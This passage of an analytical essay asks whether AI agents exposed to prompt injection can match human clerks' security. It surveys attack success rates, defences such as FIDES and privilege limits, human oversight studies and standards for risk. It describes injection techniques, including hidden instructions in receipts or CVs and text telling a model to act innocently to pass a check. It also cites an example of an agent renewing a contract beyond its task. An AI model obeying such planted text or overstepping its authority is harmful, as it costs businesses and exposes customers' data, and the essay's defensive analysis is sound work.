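David C compares the model to a "confused deputy", a program that an outsider tricks into using powers the outsider lacks. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". He says there is a good chance nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection.

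This is why he advises that a language model may be a poor choice where the remaining security risk is unacceptable. A company should assume that an attacker might gain direct use of every tool the agent has, and should reduce both the chance of this happening and the harm it would cause. For the email assistant, the company then has to decide whether it could accept a stranger searching its customer records.

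David C also fears a repeat of what happened with SQL injection. Those attacks peaked around 2010, when databases were already a core part of many websites, and better defaults came only after a decade of breaches. Companies are now building language models into their products in the same way, but they will have no equivalent of the parameterised query to adopt later.

### How published defences fared

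In 2025, Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defences of four kinds. Some added warnings or markers to the model's instructions, some trained the model on examples of attacks, some used a separate detector to screen the text, and some included a secret test that a hijacked model should fail.

All four kinds of defence did badly. Two defences that emphasised the trusted text had attack success rates as low as 1% on a standard set of attacks, but an adaptive search raised the rate above 95%. For a model trained to resist injection, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. The most resistant of four detectors failed 71% of the time. A defence that ran each task twice to catch hijacked actions failed 76% of the time against an attacker who knew nothing about it, and 95% against one who knew its design. More than 500 people attacked systems in a competition, and together they succeeded in every scenario tested.

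These rates don't predict what a fraudster with $200 would achieve at the refund desk. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all, not how much breaking it would cost. When searching for attacks that would get past the detectors, they also used the detectors' confidence scores, which a fraudster might not see. They still consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

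Their explanation for why training failed is relevant to newer models. Training on a fixed set of attacks didn't prepare models for new ones. In earlier work on image recognition, the only training that gave meaningful protection generated new attacks throughout, and it protected only against the kinds of attack it included.

### The rates in late 2026

OpenAI now trains its models in a similar way. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that OpenAI trained through self-play. The company needed a stronger attacker partly because its latest models had already saturated the commonly used tests.

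In August, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Indirect attacks, which hide instructions in emails, web pages or files, succeeded far more often. In October, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) covered the models behind the paid and free versions of ChatGPT. In the new results, as the journalist 鲍 reports in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and GPT-6 Luna resisted 99.79%. The table shows how often indirect attacks succeeded against each model.

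| Model | Results published | Indirect attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | August 2026 | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | August 2026 | 3.32% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | August 2026 | 2.94% |
| GPT-6 Sol | October 2026 | 2.87% |
| GPT-6 Luna | October 2026 | 4.20% |

If OpenAI used the same test both times, Sol improved by about a quarter and Luna got worse. At GPT-6 Sol's rate, an attacker needs about 35 attempts per success. If each attempt cost four cents, as each tailored phishing email did in Heiding and colleagues' experiment, a success would cost about $1.40.

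TechRepublic notes that the August percentages are rates in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in real use. They might also make the models look more secure than they are, because OpenAI used GPT-Red both to train the models and to test them. A different attacker may find weaknesses that GPT-Red missed. The security company PromptArmor says its *FrontierBreach*, a test of agents doing long office tasks, is the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The result suggests that a model can pass every other test and still have weaknesses, though PromptArmor has a commercial interest in it.

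Anthropic's figures don't fall steadily either. Digital Applied (2026), summarising the company's June system card, reports that adaptive attacks in coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% against Claude Opus 4.8. In September, Gray Swan's attacker succeeded in 9.26% of attempts against Fable 5.1, also in coding tasks with 200 attempts at each. That attacker may have been stronger than the one in June, so the new model isn't necessarily weaker. But a buyer who saw only the June figure would still have greatly underestimated the September rate.

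Repeated attempts raise all these rates, as VentureBeat's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 showed. If attempts against GPT-6 Sol were independent, an attacker would have a 25% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 77% chance in 50. Those estimates are probably too high for an attacker who repeats one method, because every attempt fails on some tasks, but an attacker who learns from failures might succeed more often.

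The figures also go out of date quickly. By mid-November, OpenAI had published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), and Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) had reviewed the card for Anthropic's next model.

### Has the gap with people closed?

GPT-6 Sol's rate of 2.87% is near the bottom of the range for the California hospital's staff, who clicked on between 1.8% and 30.8% of test emails. But the hospital sent a fixed set of ten emails, while OpenAI used an attacker trained to break models. A successful injection may also have already sent the data, whereas a click isn't a loss by itself.

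Some attacks are lies that could also fool a person, such as a false story about a broken lamp. The best models may already resist these as well as people do. Two of the six agents in the AgentPhishing test obeyed none of the emails tuned to them, although nobody has tried those emails on people. Other attacks are instructions planted for a model, such as white text on a receipt. Clerks hardly ever fall for these, so a model can approach their level of resistance but can hardly exceed it.

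An average over both kinds of attack can hide the problem, because the attacker chooses which to use. Suppose clerks accept 20 of every 1,000 false stories and ignore all hidden instructions. An agent accepts five of every 1,000 false stories but obeys 29 of every 1,000 hidden instructions, about GPT-6 Sol's rate in OpenAI's test. In a test with nine false stories for every hidden instruction, attackers would fool the clerks 18 times in 1,000 and the agent about seven times, so the agent would look better. But a fraudster who knows about hidden instructions will use only those against the agent and succeed 29 times in 1,000. The best attack on the clerks succeeds 20 times in 1,000, so the agent fails the parity standard. If training cut the agent's rate for hidden instructions to ten in 1,000, it would pass on success rate, though it could still lose more money than the clerks if it attracted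 more attempts.

The gap is therefore narrowing but has not clearly closed. When an attacker tries a known attack once, the best models now have failure rates low enough to compete with people's. The evidence that they can compete is much weaker when the attacker adapts and keeps trying.

### Is prompt injection like conning a person?

OpenAI argued in March 2026 that the most effective attacks on AI agents increasingly resemble social engineering. Early attackers could edit a Wikipedia page to include instructions for any AI agent that visited it. As models became less vulnerable to this, attackers began to write plausible workplace emails. OpenAI expects a "maximally intelligent" model to resist social engineering better than a human agent, but says that using such a model won't always be feasible or cost-effective.

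The successful attacks that Nasr and colleagues collected partly support this view. Many contained nothing openly hostile. Some presented the harmful action as company policy, or as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. A new employee might be fooled by the same claims, and better judgement should help against them.

There is less support for the idea that greater intelligence makes models more resistant to attack. Fable 5 scored 29.3% on a hard coding benchmark, against 13.4% for Opus 4.8, according to Digital Applied. Fable 5 also achieved the best result so far on Gray Swan's injection benchmark, but Anthropic describes its vulnerability to attacks on agents as broadly comparable to that of Opus 4.8 and another earlier model. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, capability was also only weakly linked to resistance. OpenAI's expectation remains a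 forecast because no maximally intelligent model exists to test.

Critics argue that the weakness is part of how language models work and has little to do with human gullibility. David C made this case three months before OpenAI's post, and some of the attacks fit his account better. Nasr and colleagues defeated one kind of training mainly with text that imitated the system's own instructions. Another attack used text instructing the model to behave innocently if it was only summarising the file, to pass a hidden check. A clerk who read either text would see that an outsider had written it.

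OpenAI's own figures support this. Indirect attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about 75 times as often as direct ones. We would expect the opposite pattern in people, because a clerk would probably find a demand for money stranger if it were printed on a receipt than if a customer made it in person. However, the two tests used different attacks, which may explain part of the difference.

David C's argument implies that no developer can promise an attack success rate of zero, but it doesn't say how low the rate can go, and training has already lowered it a lot. Employers can't promise that a clerk will never be fooled either, because people have no equivalent of a parameterised query. The argument is decisive when a job requires a guarantee, or when the old process was software that provided one, but it doesn't show that an agent must be easier to fool than 50 clerks.

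OpenAI's forecast and David C's warning could both be right, because the forecast is about how often attacks succeed and the warning is about whether anyone can rule them out. OpenAI and David C also agree that the practical consequence is to limit what an agent can do once someone has fooled it.

### When failure is likely

An agent is more likely to fail the parity standard if attackers control what it reads. They can then keep changing the input until the attack works, like the adversary in Comiter's example who owns the aircraft that the military's software has to recognise. A model that reads only a retailer's stock records is much harder for them to reach.

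The second condition is that attempts take little effort and nobody sees them. If an email assistant ignores a hostile message, the message may sit unread while the attacker sends another version. David C expects most attackers to need such practice, and suggests that failed attempts to use a tool could reveal the attackers early. That helps only if the company records those failures and responds to them.

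The third is that a single successful attack causes severe or permanent harm. A refund desk can tolerate attacks that succeed 1% of the time because each loss is small. The harm is permanent when a stranger reads a medical record, whereas a bank can sometimes recall a payment, as the city government in Oregon found.

The last condition is that the old process was very secure. A model that one attacker in 1,000 can fool compares well with tired clerks but poorly with a procedure that no attacker gets past. A company that tests only its new agent can easily overlook this, because it won't learn how secure the old process was.

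None of these conditions is enough by itself to keep an AI system from meeting the standard. Attackers control the messages at the refund desk, and each message takes them little effort, but the agent might still meet the standard if refunds are small and the clerks it replaces were careless.

### Three jobs

The jobs below are invented, as are the figures for the old processes.

| | Clinic's email assistant | Account-recovery chatbot | Mail sorter |
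|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers control the input | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attempts are cheap and unseen | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One success does severe harm | Yes | Often | No |
| The old process was strong | Yes | Very | No |
| Likely to meet the parity standard | No | No | Yes |

A medical clinic wants an agent with access to patients' records to answer its email. At present, when someone requests records, a receptionist phones the patient on the number the clinic already has. If one in 2,000 false requests gets past this check and the clinic receives 50 false requests a year, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 2.5%. With an agent that sends records by itself and has GPT-6 Sol's rate for indirect attacks, the chance would be 77%. Even at 0.1%, Fable 5.1's rate for a single attempt with a known attack, it would be about 5%, twice the chance with the receptionist.

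The conclusion depends on whether the receptionists make those calls. If they skip them on busy days and 2% of false requests succeed, the yearly chance of a leak is already 64%. An agent that let through only 0.1% of false requests in real use would then be much more secure than the clinic's actual practice. It would still fail the NCSC's test if the clinic couldn't tolerate a 5% yearly chance of a leak.

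When customers of an online shop forget their password, a conventional web form sends a reset link to the email address on their account. Someone who has broken into that email account can get the link, but the form doesn't send it to any other address. The shop wants to replace the form with a friendlier chatbot that can also change the address. Thieves who control a customer's email could still get in, and others could try to persuade the chatbot to change the address. Any success rate above zero for those attempts would make the new process less secure, and no number of failed attacks in testing can prove that the rate is zero.

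The comparison changes if the shop also had a telephone line for customers who could no longer open their email. The staff on that line could change the email address on an account, so a persuasive caller might already have been able to take over an account. The baseline then includes the telephone line, and the chatbot might be as secure as the staff who answered it. If so, the shop could use the chatbot for those customers and keep the form for everyone else.

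The mail sorter meets the standard. Clerks at the retailer open each incoming message and forward it to one of six departments. The company replaces them with a model that can only choose a department, so it can't open links, look up customers or send a reply. The departments keep the same staff and checks. An attacker could still plant an instruction that sends a complaint to the wrong department, where someone would have to forward it.

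The clerks were a more valuable target because they had passwords and could open links. The hospital's results suggest that many of them would click a link in a well-chosen email, and a stolen password might give an attacker far more than a misdirected complaint would. The sorter can therefore meet the parity standard even if planted instructions fool it every time. If the company later lets the sorter answer questions from customers' order histories, it will have the same weakness as the clinic's assistant, and the company will need to repeat the comparison.

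## What can be done when the AI system falls short?

The clinic's email assistant and the account-recovery chatbot both failed the parity standard, but neither organisation has to give up on AI entirely. Both can add compensating controls, which are limits or checks outside the model that reduce the harm when an attacker fools it. The options, ordered from least to most automation given up, are to limit what the agent can do, have something else check its actions, share decisions with people, keep the old process for risky cases, or not deploy the agent.

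### Giving the agent a clerk's limits

OpenAI advises giving an agent the controls a human in the same job should have. This advice assumes that outsiders will sometimes deceive whoever does the job. OpenAI describes an attack as a path from a source, meaning any text an outsider can influence, to a sink, meaning an action that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. In ChatGPT, OpenAI puts a safeguard at the sink. When its software detects that the assistant is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation, the software either asks the user to confirm or blocks the transfer. The retailer could similarly allow refunds to the original payment card but hold refunds to a new card until a person approves them.

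Some of a clerk's controls depend on the clerk's own judgement, so giving an AI agent the same written limits isn't enough. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives the example of an invoice-processing agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The vendor and amount may be permitted, so a spending limit wouldn't stop the payment. An employee would recognise that a new contract is someone else's decision, and conventional software would stop because its rules don't cover renewals. The guide recommends limiting the agent's authority to its assigned task and requiring independent approval for new commitments.

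Limits set for a clerk also depend on how fast a clerk can work, so a cap on each claim protects the company much less when a faster agent applies it. The guide suggests working out the "maximum completed effect", the worst outcome the agent can produce before someone or something else has to make a decision. At the refund desk, the rule that pauses payments after $10,000 would set that maximum.

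The company can also remove features. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional setting that turns off live web access, agent mode, file downloads and several other functions. This makes it harder for an attacker to get data out, but hidden instructions can still reach the model. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's help page, which warns that an injection could still affect "the behavior or accuracy of a response". Such limits therefore protect better against data theft than against bad decisions. For example, an injection could still lead a refund agent to approve a false claim, even if the agent can't send anything outside the company.

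### Treating the model as a compromised insider

In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Microsoft's chief executive, Nadella (2026), argues that companies should assume from the start that a model is compromised. Engineers can't trace a model's behaviour to specific training data or parameters the way they can trace a fault in traditional software to particular code. The company also remains responsible even if the vendor has given it assurances.

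Nadella proposes treating models as companies already treat powerful employees. He argues that any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or come under an attacker's control, without claiming that models are malicious. The company should establish the model's identity, restrict its access and record its actions. The software that enforces these restrictions must run outside the model, and the records must not depend on what the model reports. An authorised person should always be able to stop the model in the middle of a task.

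OpenAI's rule treats the agent as an honest employee whom an attacker might deceive. Nadella asks what the company would lose if the employee already worked for the attacker, and his question fits a hijacked model better.

The comparison with insiders is imperfect. Punishment doesn't deter a model, and one hijacked model may be running all 50 desks, so a model needs tighter restrictions than a human insider.

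### Reading with the customer's privileges

David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. While a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger who emails the company can't search its customer records, so the model reading the email shouldn't be able to either.

At the refund desk, a customer can look up their own orders and file a claim, so the agent could do both. It couldn't open another customer's record. But customers can't approve their own refunds, so under a strict reading the agent couldn't approve them either.

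The retailer could restore some automation by entitling customers to small refunds. Suppose every customer whose account is at least a year old can have one refund of up to $20 a year without giving a reason. The agent would then grant only what the customer could have got by pressing a button, and nobody would gain that refund by deceiving it. The company would lose some money to undeserved refunds.

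Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a coarser version of the same idea. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of three abilities: reading untrusted material, reaching private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating with outsiders. An agent that needs all three should work under human supervision or another reliable check. The clinic's assistant has all three. The clinic could remove the last by letting the assistant draft replies that only a receptionist can send, though Meta warns that such designs can still fail if the person approves without checking.

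### Hiding the text from the part that plans

An assistant whose job is to act on emails is of little use if it loses its powers whenever it reads one. Several research designs try to solve this by separating the model that plans from the text it can't trust. In CaMeL, an early design from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, the plan can't depend on anything the agent reads while carrying it out, according to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026).

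FIDES, a Microsoft design, is more flexible. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, explain how it could handle a request to check three emails and add any proposed meeting to the calendar:

1. The planning model asks for the emails. The software labels their text as untrusted, stores it, and gives the planner only a name for it, much like the number on a sealed envelope.
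2. The planner passes the envelope to a second model, which has no tools, and asks whether the emails contain a meeting request. The second model can answer only yes or no.
3. If the answer is yes, the second model copies the date, time and names into fixed fields. The planner sends those fields to the calendar without reading them.
4. Before any action with consequences, ordinary software checks the labels. It blocks the action if the planner chose it after reading untrusted text, with an exception for a bare yes or no, which can hardly carry an instruction.

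Costa and colleagues tested a version without the restricted yes-or-no answers on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks and attacks. With GPT-4o as the model, 152 injections succeeded against a basic agent and none against FIDES. When the researchers switched off the label checks but still hid the text, 21 succeeded. The protection reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed when nobody was attacking it:

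| Simulated setting | Basic agent, no protection | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 52.5% |
| Workplace chat | 93.3% | 47.6% |

The zero is stronger evidence than a clean test of a model would be, because it comes from a software rule that applies however an attack is worded. It still depends on correct labels and rules. Some of the loss in task completion is unavoidable, because many of the banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rule exists to prevent. Other failures came from the model misinterpreting the envelopes, and using a better model, OpenAI's o1, raised completion in the travel tasks from 41% to 68%.

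Kolluri and colleagues argue that it is unfair to compare such designs with an unprotected agent, because real agents often ask a person before each consequential action. Their design, PRUDENTIA, gives the planner the rules in advance so it can plan around them. Without asking anyone, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of the AgentDojo tasks with one model, compared with 24.3% for a basic agent that had to ask before every consequential action. PRUDENTIA can also ask the user once to vouch for an email containing ten jobs, instead of asking for approval ten times.

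These designs treat the user as trusted and the documents as untrusted, but at the refund desk the user is the customer, who may be committing fraud. The retailer would therefore have to write the plan itself: look up the order, ask the second model whether the photograph shows damage, check the limit, and refund the original card. A hidden instruction could still change the answer about damage, but it couldn't change the amount or the card, or give access to someone else's record. A hijacking could then do no more harm than an ordinary false claim, and the company would still have to compare its losses from false claims with those when clerks handle refunds.

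### Two locks or two doors

Suppose the company pays a refund only if the agent and a clerk both approve it. The clerk approves 2% of false claims and the agent approves 0.2%. If their failures are independent, the chance that both approve a false claim is 0.02 × 0.002 = 0.00004, or one in 25,000.

The combined rate is the agent's rate multiplied by the chance that a claim that has fooled the agent also fools the clerk. That chance may be far above 2%, because a claim good enough to fool one is more likely to fool the other. If it is 50%, the combined rate is 0.1%, which is 25 times what it would be if the two checks were independent. In the worst case, every claim that fools the agent also fools the clerk, so the clerk adds no protection. A second check also means that more honest customers are refused. If each check independently refuses 5% of honest claims, almost 10% of honest customers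 will fail at least one.

A second AI model is unlikely to be independent of the first, since many attacks work on models from more than one vendor. The models' ordinary mistakes also overlap. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. A refund cap is much closer to independent, because it applies whatever the receipt contains.

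An automated reviewer can help even if it isn't independent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports tests the company commissioned of its own programming agents and OpenAI's. Injections against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 19.03% of attempts when it had full access, and in 5.83% when its actions were automatically reviewed.

The arithmetic changes if customers can choose between the agent and a telephone line staffed by clerks. A fraudster will phone, so attempts on the desk will succeed at the clerks' rate of 2%. If the fraudster tries each once, the chance that at least one attempt works is about 2.2%. If 95% of customers use the agent, the average rate is 0.29%, but this understates the risk because fraudsters won't split between the agent and the phone line in the same proportion as customers.

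An old channel that stays open can cancel the whole gain from a more secure agent. An appeals process can do the same if a clerk can overturn the agent's refusal after hearing only the customer's story. The company needs to apply equally strong checks to every route that leads to a payment.

### Whether people notice

The 2% in this calculation applies to a clerk who examines the claim personally. A clerk who approves an agent's decision has a different task and may perform much worse. Two recent studies suggest that people miss most attacks, whereas Kolluri and colleagues assumed that the person would stop every one.

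In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people simulated jobs to do with an AI agent that an attacker had compromised. In one job, a note hidden in a CV changed how the agent ranked the candidates. Each participant did three of the nine jobs and saw one of three kinds of warning. Afterwards the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual, and counted the answer "unsure" as noticing.

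| Warning | Attacks noticed |
|---|---|
| One notice at the start | 8.6% |
| Reminder beside every answer | 20.0% |
| Alert that interrupts the work | 25.0% |

Interrupting people with an alert helped most when the result was easy to check. The alert raised the share who noticed the attack from 9.8% to 50% for a web search, but only from 7.9% to 15% for a travel booking. People who saw inconsistencies in the agent's work noticed 24.3% of attacks, compared with 6.9% for the others. People who trusted the agent less during the task also noticed more attacks than those who trusted it more, by a similar margin. This doesn't prove that distrust helps, because someone who notices an attack will also trust the agent less. Participants' confidence in their own ability to spot problems made no detectable difference.

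The differences between warnings are less certain than they look. The paper describes random groups of about 100 people but reports results for groups of 183, 60 and 60. The interrupting alert appeared when the agent's output was suspicious, so a company using it would need a detector for suspicious output. A paid supervisor with a checklist might do better than these participants, although people supervising an agent in the earlier dark-pattern experiment also noticed less than people working alone.

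Anthropic compared how often people and an automatic check stopped the same dangerous commands. It hired 1,053 testers to use its programming agent, which asked permission before running commands. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused these commands 13.6% of the time, while the automatic check blocked 89% of them. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

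Adding human review to the automatic check would have helped little. The automatic check missed 116 commands, and people caught only six of them, so using both would have raised the total caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. Both checks missed the other 110, compared with about 100 if their failures had been unrelated. The small gain was therefore mainly due to people approving nearly everything, and correlation explains little of it. Anthropic was defending a change to its own product, and testers with no real project at stake may have been less careful than usual. But its actual users also approve 97% of such requests.

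If a refund supervisor caught only 13.6% of the claims that fooled the agent, the success rate would fall from 0.2% to 0.17%, still far above 0.004%. The company can strengthen the supervisor's check by asking for fewer approvals and showing the order record beside the claim. It can also have the supervisor decide before seeing the agent's answer, and include known false claims to measure how many get through. A stronger check gives up more of the automation, because the supervisor again has to do a clerk's work on each claim.

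### Keeping the old process for risky cases

The clinic could let its assistant book appointments and answer questions about opening hours, while a receptionist still phones the patient before releasing any records. The assistant must have no access to the records, because an attacker may get it to ignore an instruction not to open them. Even Anthropic, which argues for less manual approval, recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

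Fixed rules should determine which cases go to people. The retailer might send a clerk every claim that is above $20, asks for payment to a new card or comes from an account less than a month old. If the agent decided which claims were risky, a fraudster could persuade it that a claim was routine. The clerks' handling of claims must also be at least as secure as the agent's, or fraudsters will ask for more than $20 so that their claims go to a clerk.

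If none of these measures reduces the risk enough, the remaining option is not to use the model. The online shop can keep its password form, and might still use a chatbot to explain the form, provided the chatbot can't change anything.

### Paying for a fallback

Nadella's emergency brake is of little use if no one can process refunds once the agent is stopped. The manager will hesitate to pull it because customers would be left waiting, and the attacker will keep collecting refunds in the meantime. A company can also lose its agent without being attacked. The Stack's *Microsoft CEO warns over concentrated AI model dependency, “hollowed out” firms* reports that the United States forced Anthropic to cut off global access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its two flagship models.

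A second vendor's model could take over during such a loss of access. It is a weaker fallback after an attack, since the same attack may work on it too. Clerks are a better fallback, but only if they still know the job and have working accounts, a current manual and a supervisor.

Suppose each of the 50 clerks cost $40,000 a year and the retailer keeps five of them (the figures are invented). The fallback costs $200,000 a year, a tenth of the wages the agent was expected to save. Five clerks can handle about a tenth of the claims, so a shutdown of ten working days would leave a backlog of about nine days' work. As insurance alone, the clerks are worth their wages if they prevent an expected loss of at least $200,000 a year, such as a 10% yearly chance of losing $2 million. A small shop with few refunds might reasonably let its customers wait instead of paying for a fallback.

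The clerks need regular practice, which they can get by processing the random sample of claims that keeps their record current. If the sample is a tenth of all claims, the average success rate of false claims would rise from 0.2% to 0.38%. With 1,000 false claims of $200 each year, that would add $360 a year in fraud.

That cost stays small only if customers can't choose to deal with a clerk. Anthropic's programming agent returns to manual approval after its automatic check has blocked three actions in a row. At a refund desk, a similar rule would let a fraudster reach a clerk by sending three obvious attacks. The retailer should instead assign each claim at random to the AI system or a clerk, and send any repeat of the claim back to the same desk.

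## Should the AI system have to be equally secure, more secure or less?

Refund caps, second checks and a standby team of clerks all cost money, so the retailer has to decide how much security is enough. It could require the agent to be as secure as the clerks, to be more secure by some margin, or to keep fraud under a fixed limit. It could also accept more fraud in return for other benefits.

### Equal: nobody ends up more exposed

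The argument for parity is that people already accept the risk of the process being replaced, and that a change wrongs someone only if it leaves that person worse off. On this view, if the AI system leaves everyone no more exposed than that process did, nobody has grounds to complain about its security.

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) take a similar position in *MARIA*, arguing that an AI system replacing an existing process should bring improvement "without added risk". They define marginal risk as the new system's risk minus the old one's, and count security as one of nine kinds of risk. Under their rule, one system beats another only if it is no worse on any dimension the evaluator selects and better on at least one.

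They also admit a weakness in the first premise. Organisations rarely measure the risks of their existing processes, and often consider them acceptable only because nothing has gone badly wrong. A customer who doesn't know how often clerks give out addresses can hardly have accepted that risk.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) uses this kind of comparison for judging tenders. Across 200 synthetic cases, an AI system paired with a person was inconsistent 0.2 percentage points less often than two people were. The paper concludes that the new pair is no worse. But this result is about consistency rather than security, so it doesn't show whether a bidder could win by hiding an instruction in a tender.

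The main problem with requiring only equal security is that total losses can stay the same while shifting to different people. Suppose the clerks' desk costs the retailer $4,000 a year in false claims and costs customers $1,000 through leaked addresses. The agent is better at spotting false claims but worse at keeping addresses private, so the retailer loses $1,000 a year and customers lose $4,000. The total is still $5,000, but customers lose four times as much as before.

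A defender of parity can reply that the second premise was about each person, so the test should apply to each group separately. That answers the objection but makes the standard much harder to meet. If a company compares 20 groups of customers, and each comparison has a 5% chance of wrongly showing a decline, there is a 64% chance that at least one group will appear worse off even if none is.

### More secure: a margin for what could go wrong

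Someone who only wants the agent to be as secure as the clerks may still require it to do better than them in testing. The test only estimates how often attacks succeed, and a trick that fools the agent can work at every desk at once. A successful trick also attracts more attackers. If the company learns too late that the agent is less secure, the clerks will have left, and rebuilding their desk could take months.

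These reasons suggest how large the margin should be. If attempts could triple and the true success rate could be twice the measured rate, the agent's measured rate has to be no more than a sixth of the clerks' rate to protect against both. A cap on refunds or a standby team would justify a smaller margin, because mistakes would cost less or be easier to reverse.

The clearest demands that an AI system be safer than the process it replaces come from road safety. Liu, Wang and Vincent report in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers* that some lawmakers and regulators considered allowing self-driving cars on the road once they were as safe as human drivers, or twice as safe. Others wanted them to be 2 to 100 times as safe, figures that Liu and colleagues say lacked a scientific foundation.

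Requiring an AI system to be much more secure than the process it replaces can keep a worse process in use, and the people harmed by that process count too. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two scenarios from a model by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves. In one, Americans can buy self-driving cars from 2020, when the cars are 10% safer than the average driver. The cars become about 90% safer by 2035 and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect, and the cars save 580,000 lives by 2070. Early introduction saved more lives over the long term in all 500 scenarios that Kalra and Groves examined.

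The argument for early deployment is weaker for security. In the model, cars deployed early improve faster because they drive more miles. An AI agent deployed early also gives attackers more practice, so its losses could rise with use unless the company fixes weaknesses faster than attackers find them. Even for cars, Kalra thought the right threshold was probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect, because a backlash after one crash could halt the industry.

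Still, if an agent would halve the $4,000 that the refund desk's clerks lose to fraud each year, and the company waits three years for one that would cut the loss by 80%, it loses an extra $6,000 in the meantime. A supporter of the margin has to show that the risk of adopting too early outweighs that loss.

### Less secure: the benefits outweigh the loss

The suitability test in Comiter's Belfer Center paper comes closest to this position, and a simple formula can make its weighing explicit. If *B* is the yearly benefit and *L* the expected yearly loss to attackers, a company should accept the less secure system when

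*B* > *L*(new) − *L*(old)

Suppose the retailer's agent works day and night. It saves $150,000 a year in wages after its own running costs, and saves honest customers waiting time worth $50,000, so *B* is $200,000. The clerks lost $4,000 a year to fraud. The agent attracts 10,000 false claims and pays 1% of them at $200 each, which costs $20,000. A 1% yearly chance of a weekend that loses $720,000 adds $7,200. The expected loss therefore rises by $23,200, far less than the benefit. (These figures are invented.)

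The condition can also hold when the people who bear the risk don't share the benefit. Suppose the agent reveals the addresses of 40 more customers a year than the clerks did, and each of them loses $2,000 to a scam. Total losses now rise by $103,200, still well below the $200,000 gain. The retailer comes out $126,800 ahead, but customers as a group gain only $50,000 from shorter waits and lose $80,000, all of it borne by the 40 victims.

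The retailer could pay the victims their $80,000 and still be $46,800 better off, which would answer most of the objection. But to ask for compensation, a victim has to know where the scammer got the address, and often neither the victim nor the retailer will find out.

Compensation also can't undo some losses. If an attacker gets the address of someone hiding from a violent former partner, no later payment restores that person's safety. A company that puts a price on this harm in its comparison treats the victim's safety as something the victim would have sold.

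The 1% annual chance of the bad weekend is a guess. If the chance is 8%, the weekend's expected cost rises to $57,600 a year, and a retailer that compensates its customers loses money by using the agent. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety-critical decisions with high uncertainty, and to harms that are hard to quantify.

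A supporter of weighing could answer that the trade-off remains even if no one estimates it. Keeping the clerks also causes losses, such as when a customer who is owed $30 gives up after an hour on hold. These losses rarely appear in a security assessment because no attacker caused them.

### Absolute: the old process is the wrong measure

Supporters of a fixed limit deny that past practice makes a risk acceptable. If clerks paid half of all false claims, an AI agent that did the same would still be a bad system. Matching the old process's security can also waste money, as it would if a shop had three people examine every $5 claim.

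Other industries have numerical limits on risk. Ziosi and colleagues mention US aviation, where failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should occur at most once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes something similar for AI. Regulators would set an acceptable failure rate for each high-risk category through public deliberation, and a system would have to demonstrate the required performance before deployment. According to the paper, no major jurisdiction has yet taken the first of these steps.

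The post *marginal risk is bs*, from the newsletter The Real AI, argues against relative standards on moral grounds. In its example, a laboratory is so careless that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, and a second, equally careless laboratory would not excuse the first. The post is about rival AI developers, each of which adds to the existing risk. Its argument is weaker when an agent replaces clerks, because the clerks' losses end when they leave. It applies more directly if the company keeps the clerks and adds an agent.

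A fixed limit can also block an improvement. If the limit applies only to AI systems, a company may have to reject an agent that exceeds it and keep clerks who lose even more. A regulator could avoid this by applying the limit to people too, but then the company would have to improve the clerks' desk or close it, and few businesses that now tolerate their clerks' losses would welcome that.

Under an absolute standard, someone also has to choose the limit. Because fraudsters adapt, a limit on successful attacks means little unless it specifies the attacker's budget. *Bounding the Black Box* acknowledges that jobs such as emergency response have no agreed failure rate and no accident record from which to derive one. A regulator in that position may ask how well people did the job before, and so return to the relative standard.

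### Who has to prove it?

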